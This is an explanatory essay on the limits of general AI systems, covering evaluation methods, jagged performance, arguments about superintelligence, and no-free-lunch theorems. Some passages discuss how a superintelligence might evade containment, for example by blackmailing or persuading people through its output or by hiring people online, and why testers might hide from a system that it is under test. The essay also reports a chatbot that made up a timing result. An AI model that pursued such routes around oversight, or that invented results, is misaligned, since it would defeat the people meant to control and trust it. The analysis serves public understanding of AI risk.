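# The limits and failure modes of general AI systems, and how claims about them are assessed

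## What it means to say that an AI system has a limit

General AI systems are AI systems that can attempt tasks in many fields. The leading examples today are language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, and agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps. A limit of such a system is something it cannot do, or a level of performance it cannot exceed, under stated conditions. A failure mode is a kind of error that it makes repeatedly and for an identifiable reason. People have proposed limits on machine intelligence since the first programs were written. Some of these limits are theorems and still hold, while others held only until someone built a better machine.

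In 2026, AI helped prove a famous mathematical conjecture, yet many models failed a much easier question. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had worked it out with the company's model Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step by computer the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The easier question, which had spread online in February, was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to get there too. The company Opper asked 53 models once each, and 42 said to walk, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*. The same article reports that on a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was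 right 50.1% of the time and humans 90.1%. Newer models may well do better on both, but *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) still found basic blunders worth explaining in September.

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Karpathy wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail badly, "and it’s not always obvious which is which." In people, abilities rise together, so failing an easy question is decent evidence that a person would also fail harder ones. That inference is mostly unreliable for a jagged system.

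Karpathy has since offered a partial explanation, which The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarizes. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that pass a check. Models improve fastest at code and mathematics because these can be checked automatically, while writing and consulting have no clear measure of success. This can't be the whole explanation, because a clock reading is about as easy to check as a sum. Perhaps developers had trained models less on reading clocks.

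### Scopes and grounds

The scope of a limit claim is what it covers. The widest claims cover any possible agent, such as the claim that nothing, no matter how it is built, could forecast a chaotic system past a certain horizon. Other claims cover one method of building AI. In 2022, for example, Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. The narrowest claims, such as the clock result, cover one system under one test.

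People easily move from the narrow claims to the wide ones. In the car-wash result, 11 of the 53 models did not give the wrong answer. Unless all 11 were lucky, the fault belongs to particular models and not to the method, so it would be a mistake to conclude that language models cannot notice an unstated requirement.

Even the term "one system" can be ambiguous, because a model always runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Karpathy thinks many disputes about AI arise because one group has tried a free chatbot's voice mode while the other uses the newest models in professional coding harnesses, so the two groups are judging different systems. In one widely shared clip, a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,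 explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. The inability to keep time was therefore a limit of the harness. Making up a number was a separate failure that the missing tool doesn't excuse.

There are four common grounds for limit claims:

- A theorem is the strongest, but it binds only systems that meet its assumptions, and most of the argument is usually about whether real systems do.
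- A physical argument starts from a fact about the world, such as how fast small disturbances grow, and holds for any agent that has to work with the same measurements.
- An experiment shows directly only what some system did on some day. Getting from there to a whole method takes a further argument that every system built that way shares the fault.
- A trend is the weakest ground, since it assumes that whatever has held so far will go on holding.

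The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose October 2025 lecture R&D World covered, uses the last two. Marcus argued from a trend that the gains from larger models and more data had begun to fade, citing the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5. He also argued from repeated failures that these systems go wrong outside their training distribution. A distribution is the pattern of cases, with their frequencies, from which training or test examples are drawn. The argument from failures has held up better, in that odd failures on unfamiliar cases have continued. The trend was a poor guide to what came next: the Riemann proof followed 13 months later. (Strictly, Marcus's claim was about scale, and some of the progress since came from other changes in training.)

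### Dreyfus on programs and on computers

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made claims about AI's limits at two different scopes, and they fared very differently. He began with the symbolic programs of the day, in which programmers wrote out facts and rules explicitly and the program searched through combinations of them, often using rules of thumb to keep the search short. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus compared this forecast with the record. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with little success. In every area Dreyfus examined,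 early success had led to optimism, and then progress had stalled. His argument, based on a trend in one method, was right, and Simon's deadline passed without either prediction coming true.

Dreyfus then argued that digital computers in general are limited because they can take in only discrete, unambiguous facts. In betting on a horse race, the horse's age, jockey and past performance matter, but so might an allergy to goldenrod or a fight between the jockey and the owner. A person keeps such possibilities at the edge of awareness without listing them. A machine could never finish examining every possibly relevant fact, and if it excluded some in advance, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Dreyfus found a similar problem in language, where the meaning of each word depends on a context made up of other words.

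From this he drew up a table of intelligent activities and the kinds of program that suited them. He listed "None" for translating natural language, guessing riddles and recognizing varied patterns. He thought computers could handle chess, go and proofs in the harder parts of mathematics only to a small extent, and that major progress in both groups would require an entirely different sort of machine.

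Digital computers now do all of these things. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, judged that Dreyfus was often right in 1965, and for the right reasons, but pushed his predictions to extremes and failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods. That seems fair. The horse-race argument is a serious problem for a program whose author must list the relevant facts beforehand, but much less of one for a neural network, which learns from examples what to attend to and runs on the same digital hardware. Dreyfus even granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device that processes information, including the brain. He set that possibility aside because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long, but both obstacles depended on the knowledge and computers of 1965. He also grew more confident over the course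 of the paper, writing about three-quarters of the way through that the boundary "may be near" and twenty pages later that it "is near".

### Why successes and failures weigh differently

To say that an AI system cannot do a task is to claim that every attempt would fail, including those nobody has made yet. One genuine success refutes the claim, but failures, however many, show only that those attempts failed. Alan Turing argued similarly in 1950 that no amount of searching for laws of human behavior would justify saying that none exist.

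Failures are still evidence that a system lacks an ability, and we can roughly estimate how strong that evidence is. If a system with the ability would fail any given attempt with probability *q*, then *n* independent failures multiply the odds that the tested system lacks it by 1/*q*ⁿ. When *q* is one half, ten failures multiply the odds by about a thousand. But if all ten attempts used the same bad prompt or lacked the same tool, they are not independent, and the last nine add almost no evidence.

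How much a failure shows about a system's limits depends on elicitation, the effort made to get the system's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or more computation. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's model o3 solved 5.6% of a set of visual puzzles, and 29.2% when the researchers let it write and run Python code. Anybody who had stopped at the first figure would have understated the model's success rate about fivefold, and the researchers expect that other prompts might raise it further. Elicitation matters most when people argue that a system is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability.

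A single success disproves the claim that a system cannot do a task, but not the claim that it cannot do the task reliably. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who say that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". On that definition, a lucky success is not a capability, and only repeated trials can show whether the model has one.

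### Performance and competence

Researchers often compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score measures performance, but people usually want to know about competence, the underlying ability that the tasks are supposed to call on. This distinction comes from the study of human cognition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it in both directions, since a system can pass a single test without having the capacity being tested, or fail one despite having it. Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the models get neither.

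The study by Beger and colleagues contains an example of each error. Their benchmark, ConceptARC, has 480 puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for both the rule and the finished grid, and then read the rules.

When the puzzles came as images, the models often found the right rule and still got the grid wrong. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid on only 29.2%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. One recurring error was misjudging the size of the grid in the picture, which has nothing to do with abstract reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), call it "auxiliary oversight"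 when an evaluator treats every such failure as proof that the ability is missing.

When the puzzles were given as text, with a number for each color, the error was in the opposite direction, and o3's score overstated its grasp of the intended concepts. It scored about as well as people did, 75.6% against 73%, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept. For people the share was about 7%, though the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, and might have used number tricks too if they had been given numbers. In one puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colors that appeared least often, sorted their code numbers and returned the second smallest. The code numbers were arbitrary, but this rule fitted the examples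 and gave the right answer. The models' stated rules seem to reflect what they did, since their output grids matched the rules in over 90% of the cases the team examined.

### Borrowing controls from psychology

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a co-author of that study, thinks the field lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should borrow them from people who study animals and babies. These researchers also study minds that may not work like an adult human's, and they have learned to distrust impressive behavior. Mitchell made this case in a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and in a written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

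The classic warning is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 found the ability genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was reading expressions to know when to stop. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes the machine equivalent, a network that classified skin lesions accurately partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

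Controls can also overturn a conclusion that a subject lacks an ability. Infants under about nine months don't search for a hidden toy, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers argued that the infants may know it exists but forget to search or fail to coordinate the movements.

Mitchell's longest example shows how much work this takes. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that infants preferred the puppet from whichever scene had the bouncing. The original team replied in 2015 that the second group's scenes had obscured the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell would like AI researchers to show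 the same persistence, try novel variations on test items and study errors closely, instead of creating ever harder benchmarks.

I would not apply this to every limit claim.

Where anyone can check the product itself, as with the Riemann proof, how the machine produced it doesn't matter to the claim "a machine cannot prove this". Controls matter when somebody wants to infer from a score what a system will do on other tasks. AI systems can also change before a dispute about controls is settled. The puppet dispute took 17 years, and infants did not change in the meantime. Beger and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the developers had released much stronger models before the paper was due to appear at NeurIPS 2026. The percentages are therefore out of date, but the 480 puzzles and the request to state the rule work just as well on a newer model.

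## The argument that a superintelligence should be assigned no particular weakness

Researchers can test claims about an existing model by running controls, but they can't do this for a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, because nobody has built one yet. People still confidently claim that one would never understand love or self-sacrifice, or that it would overlook some plan they find obvious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replies that if a person can see a mistake coming, a mind far better at seeing mistakes should see it too and avoid it. So nobody should assign such a system any particular weakness in advance, however many it may turn out to have.

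Yudkowsky developed this argument mainly on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and on the forum LessWrong. It uses two forms of what he calls efficiency, one concerning the system's estimates and the other its plans. It also uses a property he calls cognitive uncontainability, which concerns what an observer can imagine the system doing.

### Efficient estimates and efficient plans

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls a system epistemically efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors there. For example, a superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but a person should not expect it to overestimate the number by 10%. The system could follow whatever reasoning led the person to expect that, and would then lower its estimate.

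Write *x* for the true value, *y* for the system's estimate and *c* for any circumstance that the observer can recognize. Efficiency then means that, by the observer's own reckoning, the expected error is zero:

E(*y* − *x* | *c*) = 0 for every *c*

The condition has to hold for each *c* separately. If a system guessed too high every winter and too low by the same amount every summer, its average error over the year would be zero, but anyone who knew the season could correct its guesses.

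An efficient system can still make large errors. The expected squared error equals the square of the expected error plus the error's variance. Efficiency makes the expected error zero but does not limit the variance. For example, an estimate that is always off by 10% is efficient if the observer thinks it is equally likely to be too high or too low.

The closest everyday comparison is the price of a heavily traded share. Share prices can be badly wrong, but people who think they can reliably predict 10% moves over a month from public information are almost always mistaken. But an insider who has seen unpublished accounts can predict the market's error, and somebody who knows how many coins are in their own pocket could predict a superintelligence's error about the number. So the argument requires the system to have the observer's evidence as well as the observer's powers of reasoning, and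 Yudkowsky's star example covers only the reasoning. Overseers who hide a fact from an AI system, such as whether a situation is a test, may therefore be able to predict mistakes that the system cannot.

Instrumental efficiency is the equivalent property for plans. A system has it, relative to an observer, if the plan it chooses serves its own goals at least as well as the best plan the observer can think of. Yudkowsky's usual illustration is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody argues that it would follow plan X, and a listener thinks of plan Y, which would make more paperclips. The listener should then expect the AI not to follow X, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X a hidden advantage. But the listener can't conclude that it would follow Y, because there might be an even better plan.

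### Predicting the winner without the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues that people can predict some things about a smarter system even when they can't predict exactly what it will do. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself. The article's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. That player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, because it is very good at choosing moves that make winning likely. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program gets stronger, people become surer of the final result and less sure of its next move.

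Confidence that Deep Blue will win comes from knowing that its moves will work together toward a win, which a separate forecast for each move leaves out. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves each turn, and a spectator with no idea which it will choose gives each a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for any given turn is the same for both programs. But if only one of the 20 moves were good enough each time, RandomBlue would get through a 40-move game without a mistake about once in 10⁵² games.

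A spectator who knows some chess should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves by the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, it has probably found something good, and its opponent should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered.

The same reasoning applies to systems that aren't intelligent. Somebody who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature tomorrow afternoon without knowing when the heating will switch on. To predict this, people need to know what outcome the system works toward and have good reason to think it can achieve it. A long record of wins gives them that reason for chess programs, but there is no such record for a superintelligence acting in the wider world.

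Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. No player is uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, because people can already play perfectly. An agent can be uncontainable without having superior ability. A fairly incompetent program can surprise people by searching where they would not have looked, so a surprising move is poor evidence of intelligence.

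In the strong form, the observer would not recognize the winning strategy even after seeing it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might have thought of running river water through it. Shown a drawing of an air conditioner, the same person would have had no reason to think it would work, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* points out that if a system's strategies are similarly unrecognizable to us, we may be unable to set a low upper bound on how well it could do.

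Some things would still be impossible for a superintelligence. *Strong uncontainability*, a LessWrong page on the idea, gives the example of turning lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Chemists know the rules well enough to be confident that no agent could do this, however clever. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people keep finding surprising ways to exploit it. Our confidence that a superintelligence could not do something should therefore depend on how well we understand the domain.

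### How far the argument reaches

The argument does not rule out particular weaknesses in today's models. Most of the models that Opper asked about the car wash made an error that nearly any adult would have caught, so they are not efficient relative to those adults on that sort of question. According to Arbital, no known agent was instrumentally efficient relative to humanity outside very narrow domains such as tic-tac-toe. Even the best chess programs of the time sometimes made moves that a grandmaster with hours to think might have improved on. But the same programs were efficient relative to an ordinary player, who should have assumed that any move that looked like a mistake was a good one.

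Corporations are not efficient either, although some people call them superintelligences. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom outsiders had considered a bad choice for years. If companies were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant design any human could imagine just by writing the right contract.

One commenter on the Arbital article offered a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient, in the sense that people could not predict its errors. Assume that the system corrects any bias it knows about, and that it is better than people at predicting its own errors. If a person could predict one of its errors, the system could predict it too, and would already have corrected it. The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption. A system could far exceed the best humans in *nearly* all intellectual work and still be poor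 at spotting its own errors, much as some superhuman Go programs lose to tricks that amateurs can learn. Efficiency is therefore a separate prediction, not part of the definition of superintelligence. A defender of the idea in the same comments called it extremely plausible given enough cognitive power.

Another commenter objected that very little depends on efficiency, because an AI system could become dangerous or very valuable long before it was better than people in every way. The defender granted that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. This seems right, and it should worry people who hope to find a flaw in a powerful system, because a system with a predictable weakness could still do a lot of harm.

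### Mistakes that nobody can name in advance

The title of the essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) appears to directly contradict this argument. The essay argues that people and machines acquire skill by trying things and failing, and that reading about a task cannot fully replace this. It adds that there is always a harder problem, so a more capable system would move on to harder problems and fail at those. Such a system would also have trouble judging its own limits, and if it attempted something radically new, nobody's existing knowledge could help it.

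One reader replied that the mathematician Andrew Wiles made an error in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that errors like this do nothing to help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. Another thought that known facts might be enough to do many things nobody has tried, without new experiments. A third expected mistakes to almost disappear at extreme levels of intelligence, because a simulation made of millions of identical parts has few unknowns to fit and so should work well in new cases. That is too optimistic, since even a perfect simulation gives poor forecasts where tiny errors in the starting measurements grow quickly.

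In answering them, the author conceded that people will not be able to recognize a superintelligence's errors, which is the point that matters most for Yudkowsky's argument. The author also thinks that such a system could kill us if it wanted to, and that its fallibility adds to the danger, since it might destroy us by accident while attempting physics it had not mastered. The essay and Yudkowsky's claim can both be right, because in terms of the formula the essay is about the variance of the error and the claim is about its expected value.

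The two views could conflict over self-calibration. If a superintelligence regularly overrated its chances on unfamiliar problems, people could predict the direction of that error without understanding the problems. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the system could check its own record and lower its estimates. The essay partly anticipates this answer and suggests that a system that knew it might destroy itself by accident could become cautious and refuse some requests. But a record helps only with failures the system survives, so neither the system nor anyone watching could use one to correct for a disaster that can happen only once.

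### Intelligence and power

Other critics doubt that better estimates and plans would give a system much power. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Einstein would have had to force it in. He also cited the Australian soldiers who set out in the 1930s to kill large numbers of emus with machine guns and failed when the birds scattered. He granted, however, that we have no reason to think human intelligence is anywhere near the natural limit.

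Instrumental efficiency is compatible with every one of these stories, because it only compares the plans that are available. If no plan would get the cat into the carrier, an efficient agent fails as well. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) disputes that a superintelligence would be so short of plans. With nothing but an internet connection, it could trade shares, hire people and rent computers, and text can persuade or blackmail a human in ways that don't work on a cat. MIRI also argues that repeated encounters favor the more intelligent side. People began by fighting rats with clubs and cats and moved on to traps, poison and birth control. (There are still plenty of rats, and MIRI concedes that our dominance over other species is imperfect.)

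François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that our environment, rather than our brains, limits our intelligence. If brains were what counted, he wrote, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional control over their circumstances, and they don't. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that all human brains are slight variants of one design, so the differences between them are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that was no reason to conclude that humans would never reach the Moon. No human could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the world's best players, whereas AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself. This refutes the inference from IQ. It is a weaker answer to the point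 about environments, since a program can play millions of games of Go in days, and practice in most of the world is slower and more expensive.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the distinction between intelligence and power more carefully in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools give them far more power. They regard AI as another such tool, so they argue that AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

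They make an exception for chess, which rewards fast calculation and where a human partner can rarely improve on the machine's move. But they think few real tasks are like this. Many have a high "irreducible error", caused by chance in the events themselves, and trained people are already close to it. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Existing tests are weak evidence about that kind of persuasion because participants have little to lose. In one study, some had nothing at stake, and others risked something like a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

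Even if both predictions are correct, an AI could still be efficient relative to every human forecaster, meaning that people can't do better than it but might do just as well. If chance decides most of the outcome, the AI and the human team could both have an expected error of zero and about the same variance.

Yudkowsky already addressed tools in his reply to Chollet, arguing that chimpanzees had the same planet to work with but never built a technological civilization, so brains had some part in who got the tools. MIRI also describes a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who were led by four chess masters and coordinated in an online forum. His win suggests that human minds don't combine very well. Markets are a better example of minds combining well, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that a superintelligence would have to contend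 with markets and whole societies that adapt to whatever it does. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this, because full efficiency is relative to all of humanity, including its institutions, which is a much higher bar than outthinking any one person.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They want to audit and monitor AI systems, and give each one only the access its task requires, so that capability doesn't turn into power. Instrumental efficiency doesn't rule this out, since it covers only the options a system has. Uncontainability is the bigger problem, because people block the routes they have thought of, and a superintelligence might have others that they wouldn't recognize on sight. Such routes are more likely to run through the people who read the system's output than through a computer cut off from the network, because engineers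 understand the computer far better than anyone understands people.

### Bottlenecks that intelligence does not remove

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, argues that even a system with broad access would have to wait for things to happen. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, an October 2026 column in The Korea Times, he accepts that AI has transformed fields where feedback is quick and clear. He mentions that OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Cancer research, by contrast, needs experiments on living bodies that take years to respond.

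Mukunda's main example is the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. He adds that progress takes more resources as a field matures. In the early 1970s, for example, doubling the density of computer chips took less than one-eighteenth of the researchers it takes today.

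The arithmetic behind this is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot go any faster, and the rest goes *s* times faster, then the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

The overall speedup can never exceed 1/*f*, no matter how large *s* is. Yudkowsky allows for such bottlenecks. In his reply to Chollet, he imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't do new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that progress in AI might be 50 times faster. By the formula, that implies an *f* of about 2%. If half of the work had to wait for the outside world, progress would be slightly less than twice as fast. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the size of *f*, which is surely tiny in pure mathematics and large in a drug trial that follows patients for years.

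Intelligence can also change *f*. Yudkowsky argues that smart agents look for ways around a bottleneck and often find one. The 4% at Los Alamos was a share of the cost of one way of making a bomb, and a cheaper method of separating uranium would have changed that share. One of Mukunda's own stories supports this. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', and his airplane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda tells the story to show the value of feedback, but it also shows that people with a good idea can get feedback faster and more cheaply than their rivals.

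Some delays are harder to shorten. Mukunda, citing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Self-driving cars improved through a loop of practice and correction much like the one AlphaZero used to learn chess. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the process took over two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the earlier ones had proved safe.

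Yudkowsky warns against assuming that an AI that needs some experience must need enough to slow it down a lot. He calls this kind of mistake "bounded, therefore harmless", and gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill anyone in a fireproof suit. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that waits for experience or physical processes are short, which has to be settled field by field. A superintelligence that needed a new power plant, for example, would still have to wait for the concrete to set, and people might use that time to find out what the plant was for. Such waits are not weaknesses in Yudkowsky's sense, because a person could not name a faster plan that the system had missed.

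## Mathematical arguments against general intelligence

Two papers from 2026 argue on mathematical grounds that no machine could be good at everything it turns to. This limit is different from physical delays, such as waiting for concrete to set, which could slow a superintelligence without making it less general. One paper denies that any intelligence is general, including human intelligence, while the other holds that people have general intelligence and machines never will.

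*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer hard, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

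The paper concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a poor goal for the field because a system that met a definition based on human abilities wouldn't be general, and no system could meet a definition that covers every possible task. It bases the second claim on the no-free-lunch theorem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known version of the theorem in 1996. It concerns learners, meaning any procedure that takes examples with their correct answers and predicts the answers to further cases. Suppose there is a finite set *X* of possible inputs, and each has a correct answer, yes or no. The learner sees the answers for a subset *S* and predicts the rest. If every way of assigning answers to the inputs is equally likely, then every learner has the same expected accuracy on the inputs it has not seen:

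E[share of the inputs in *X* ∖ *S* that the learner gets right] = 1/2

For example, three yes-or-no questions about a mushroom (whether it has a red cap, white spots and a ring on its stem) distinguish eight kinds. A forager knows whether five of them are poisonous and has to guess about the other three. There are 2³ = 8 possible combinations of answers for those three. If the forager guesses that all three are poisonous, all three guesses are right in one combination, two are right in three, one is right in three and none is right in one. That makes 12 correct guesses over eight combinations, an average of 1.5 out of 3. Any other set of guesses gives the same tally. So a forager who studied the five known kinds closely does no better, averaged over all eight combinations, than one who ignored them or one who bet against the evidence.

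*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2022) states that, for any given amount of error, every learner makes that much error in the same number of situations. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that this is because every situation in which a learner does well has a counterpart, with all the unseen answers reversed, in which it does just as badly. The training examples don't count toward the score because Wolpert wanted to leave out the mere ability to repeat them, as he explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

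*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarizes another version that does not use the average. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do poorly, although another learner would get everything right. This is enough to show that no single learner is best at everything, which hardly anyone disputes.

### General or universal

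LeCun had already argued against general intelligence on a podcast. In December 2025, two months before the paper, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the distribution it learns from. But he thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis considered a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That is the standard set by a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and he thought human brains and today's large AI models approximately meet it. He was impressed that brains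 evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they deny both kinds of generality. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if brains are, they say, real ones have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny sliver of the possible problems. (Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a similar restriction. Goldblum and colleagues note that they can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and so fall short of a Turing machine even when they write out their reasoning.)

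A simple count supports the point about finite resources. If *n* yes-or-no features describe each input, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and storing an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for each takes 2ⁿ bits. With 60 features, that is about 10¹⁸ bits, or 144 million gigabytes, which is more than any brain could hold. A learner could save space by finding a pattern in the answers, but an arbitrary list almost never has one.

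This shows that Hassabis's definition describes an idealized brain. It doesn't refute him, because he specified enough memory, but a real brain could learn almost none of the problems his definition covers. However, nearly all of those problems are patternless lists, which nobody is likely to want an AI system to learn. The two sides agree on the mathematics and mostly disagree about whether "general" should mean every possible problem or only the ones that come up in practice.

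### Why the average may not describe the world

The theorem's equal weighting is a strong assumption, equivalent to choosing the answer for every input by a fair coin toss. In such a world, the five known mushrooms would carry no information about the other three, and nobody could learn anything from experience.

Suppose instead that the five known kinds fit the simple rule that red caps are poisonous, and that there is a 50% chance the rule covers all eight kinds. Otherwise, a coin flip decides each missing answer, as before. A forager who follows the rule expects to get 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 of the three missing answers right, while one who bets against it expects to get 0.75. Favoring this one pattern is enough to make the theorem no longer apply.

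Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data tend to follow simple patterns. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A random string of bits almost never has a program much shorter than itself. The chance of saving *k* bits or more is at most 2^(1−*k*), so at most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

Real data compress far better than random data. The researchers trained networks on image collections and tables of data, then used the networks to encode the correct labels. For most of the datasets, the encoded labels took up much less space than the raw ones, even counting the size of the network and the code to run it. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

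Networks also seem to be biased toward simple patterns. The researchers gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and the bias toward simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 models, whose internal settings were random, tended to produce simple sequences, such as a single symbol repeated.

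In one experiment, the researchers turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into small images, with one pixel for each column, and trained an image-recognition network on them. Such networks are designed for images in which neighboring pixels are related. These tables had no such structure, but the network still predicted well. This suggests that a bias toward simplicity can help a learner perform well far outside the field its designers had in mind. The tasks were mostly small, standard classification problems, so the result doesn't show that one learner will do well at everything people care about.

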